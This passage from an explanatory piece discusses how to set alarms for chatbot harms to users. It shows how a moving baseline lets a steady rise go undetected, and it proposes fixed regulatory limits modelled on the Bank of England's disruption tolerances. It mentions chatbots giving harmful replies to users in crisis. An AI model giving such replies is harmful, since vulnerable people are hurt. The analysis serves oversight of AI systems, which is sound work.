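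3. **Set tolerances.** These could cover sudden spikes, increases that last for a set period, and limits for particular harms.

Databases also hold too few incidents for reliable baselines. The large volumes of conversations belong to private companies, which would probably have to pool their figures.

The method's main weakness is that it treats a bad baseline as normal. If 0.07% of 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania every week, that is 560,000 people, but an alarm that responds only to change won't go off. A moving baseline can also hide a steady rise. Suppose the company compares each week with the average of the previous four, and the rate grows by 1% a week. After a year the rate is 68% higher, but no week is more than about 3% above its baseline, so the alarm never goes off. With a fixed baseline, it would go off after 11 weeks.

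A fixed limit would solve part of this problem. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service is intolerable, whatever the usual level. A regulator could set a similar limit for chatbots, for example on the share of users in crisis who receive a harmful reply. Until someone sets one, Gomez and colleagues expect each developer to choose its own baseline by default, with nobody checking why the baselines differ.
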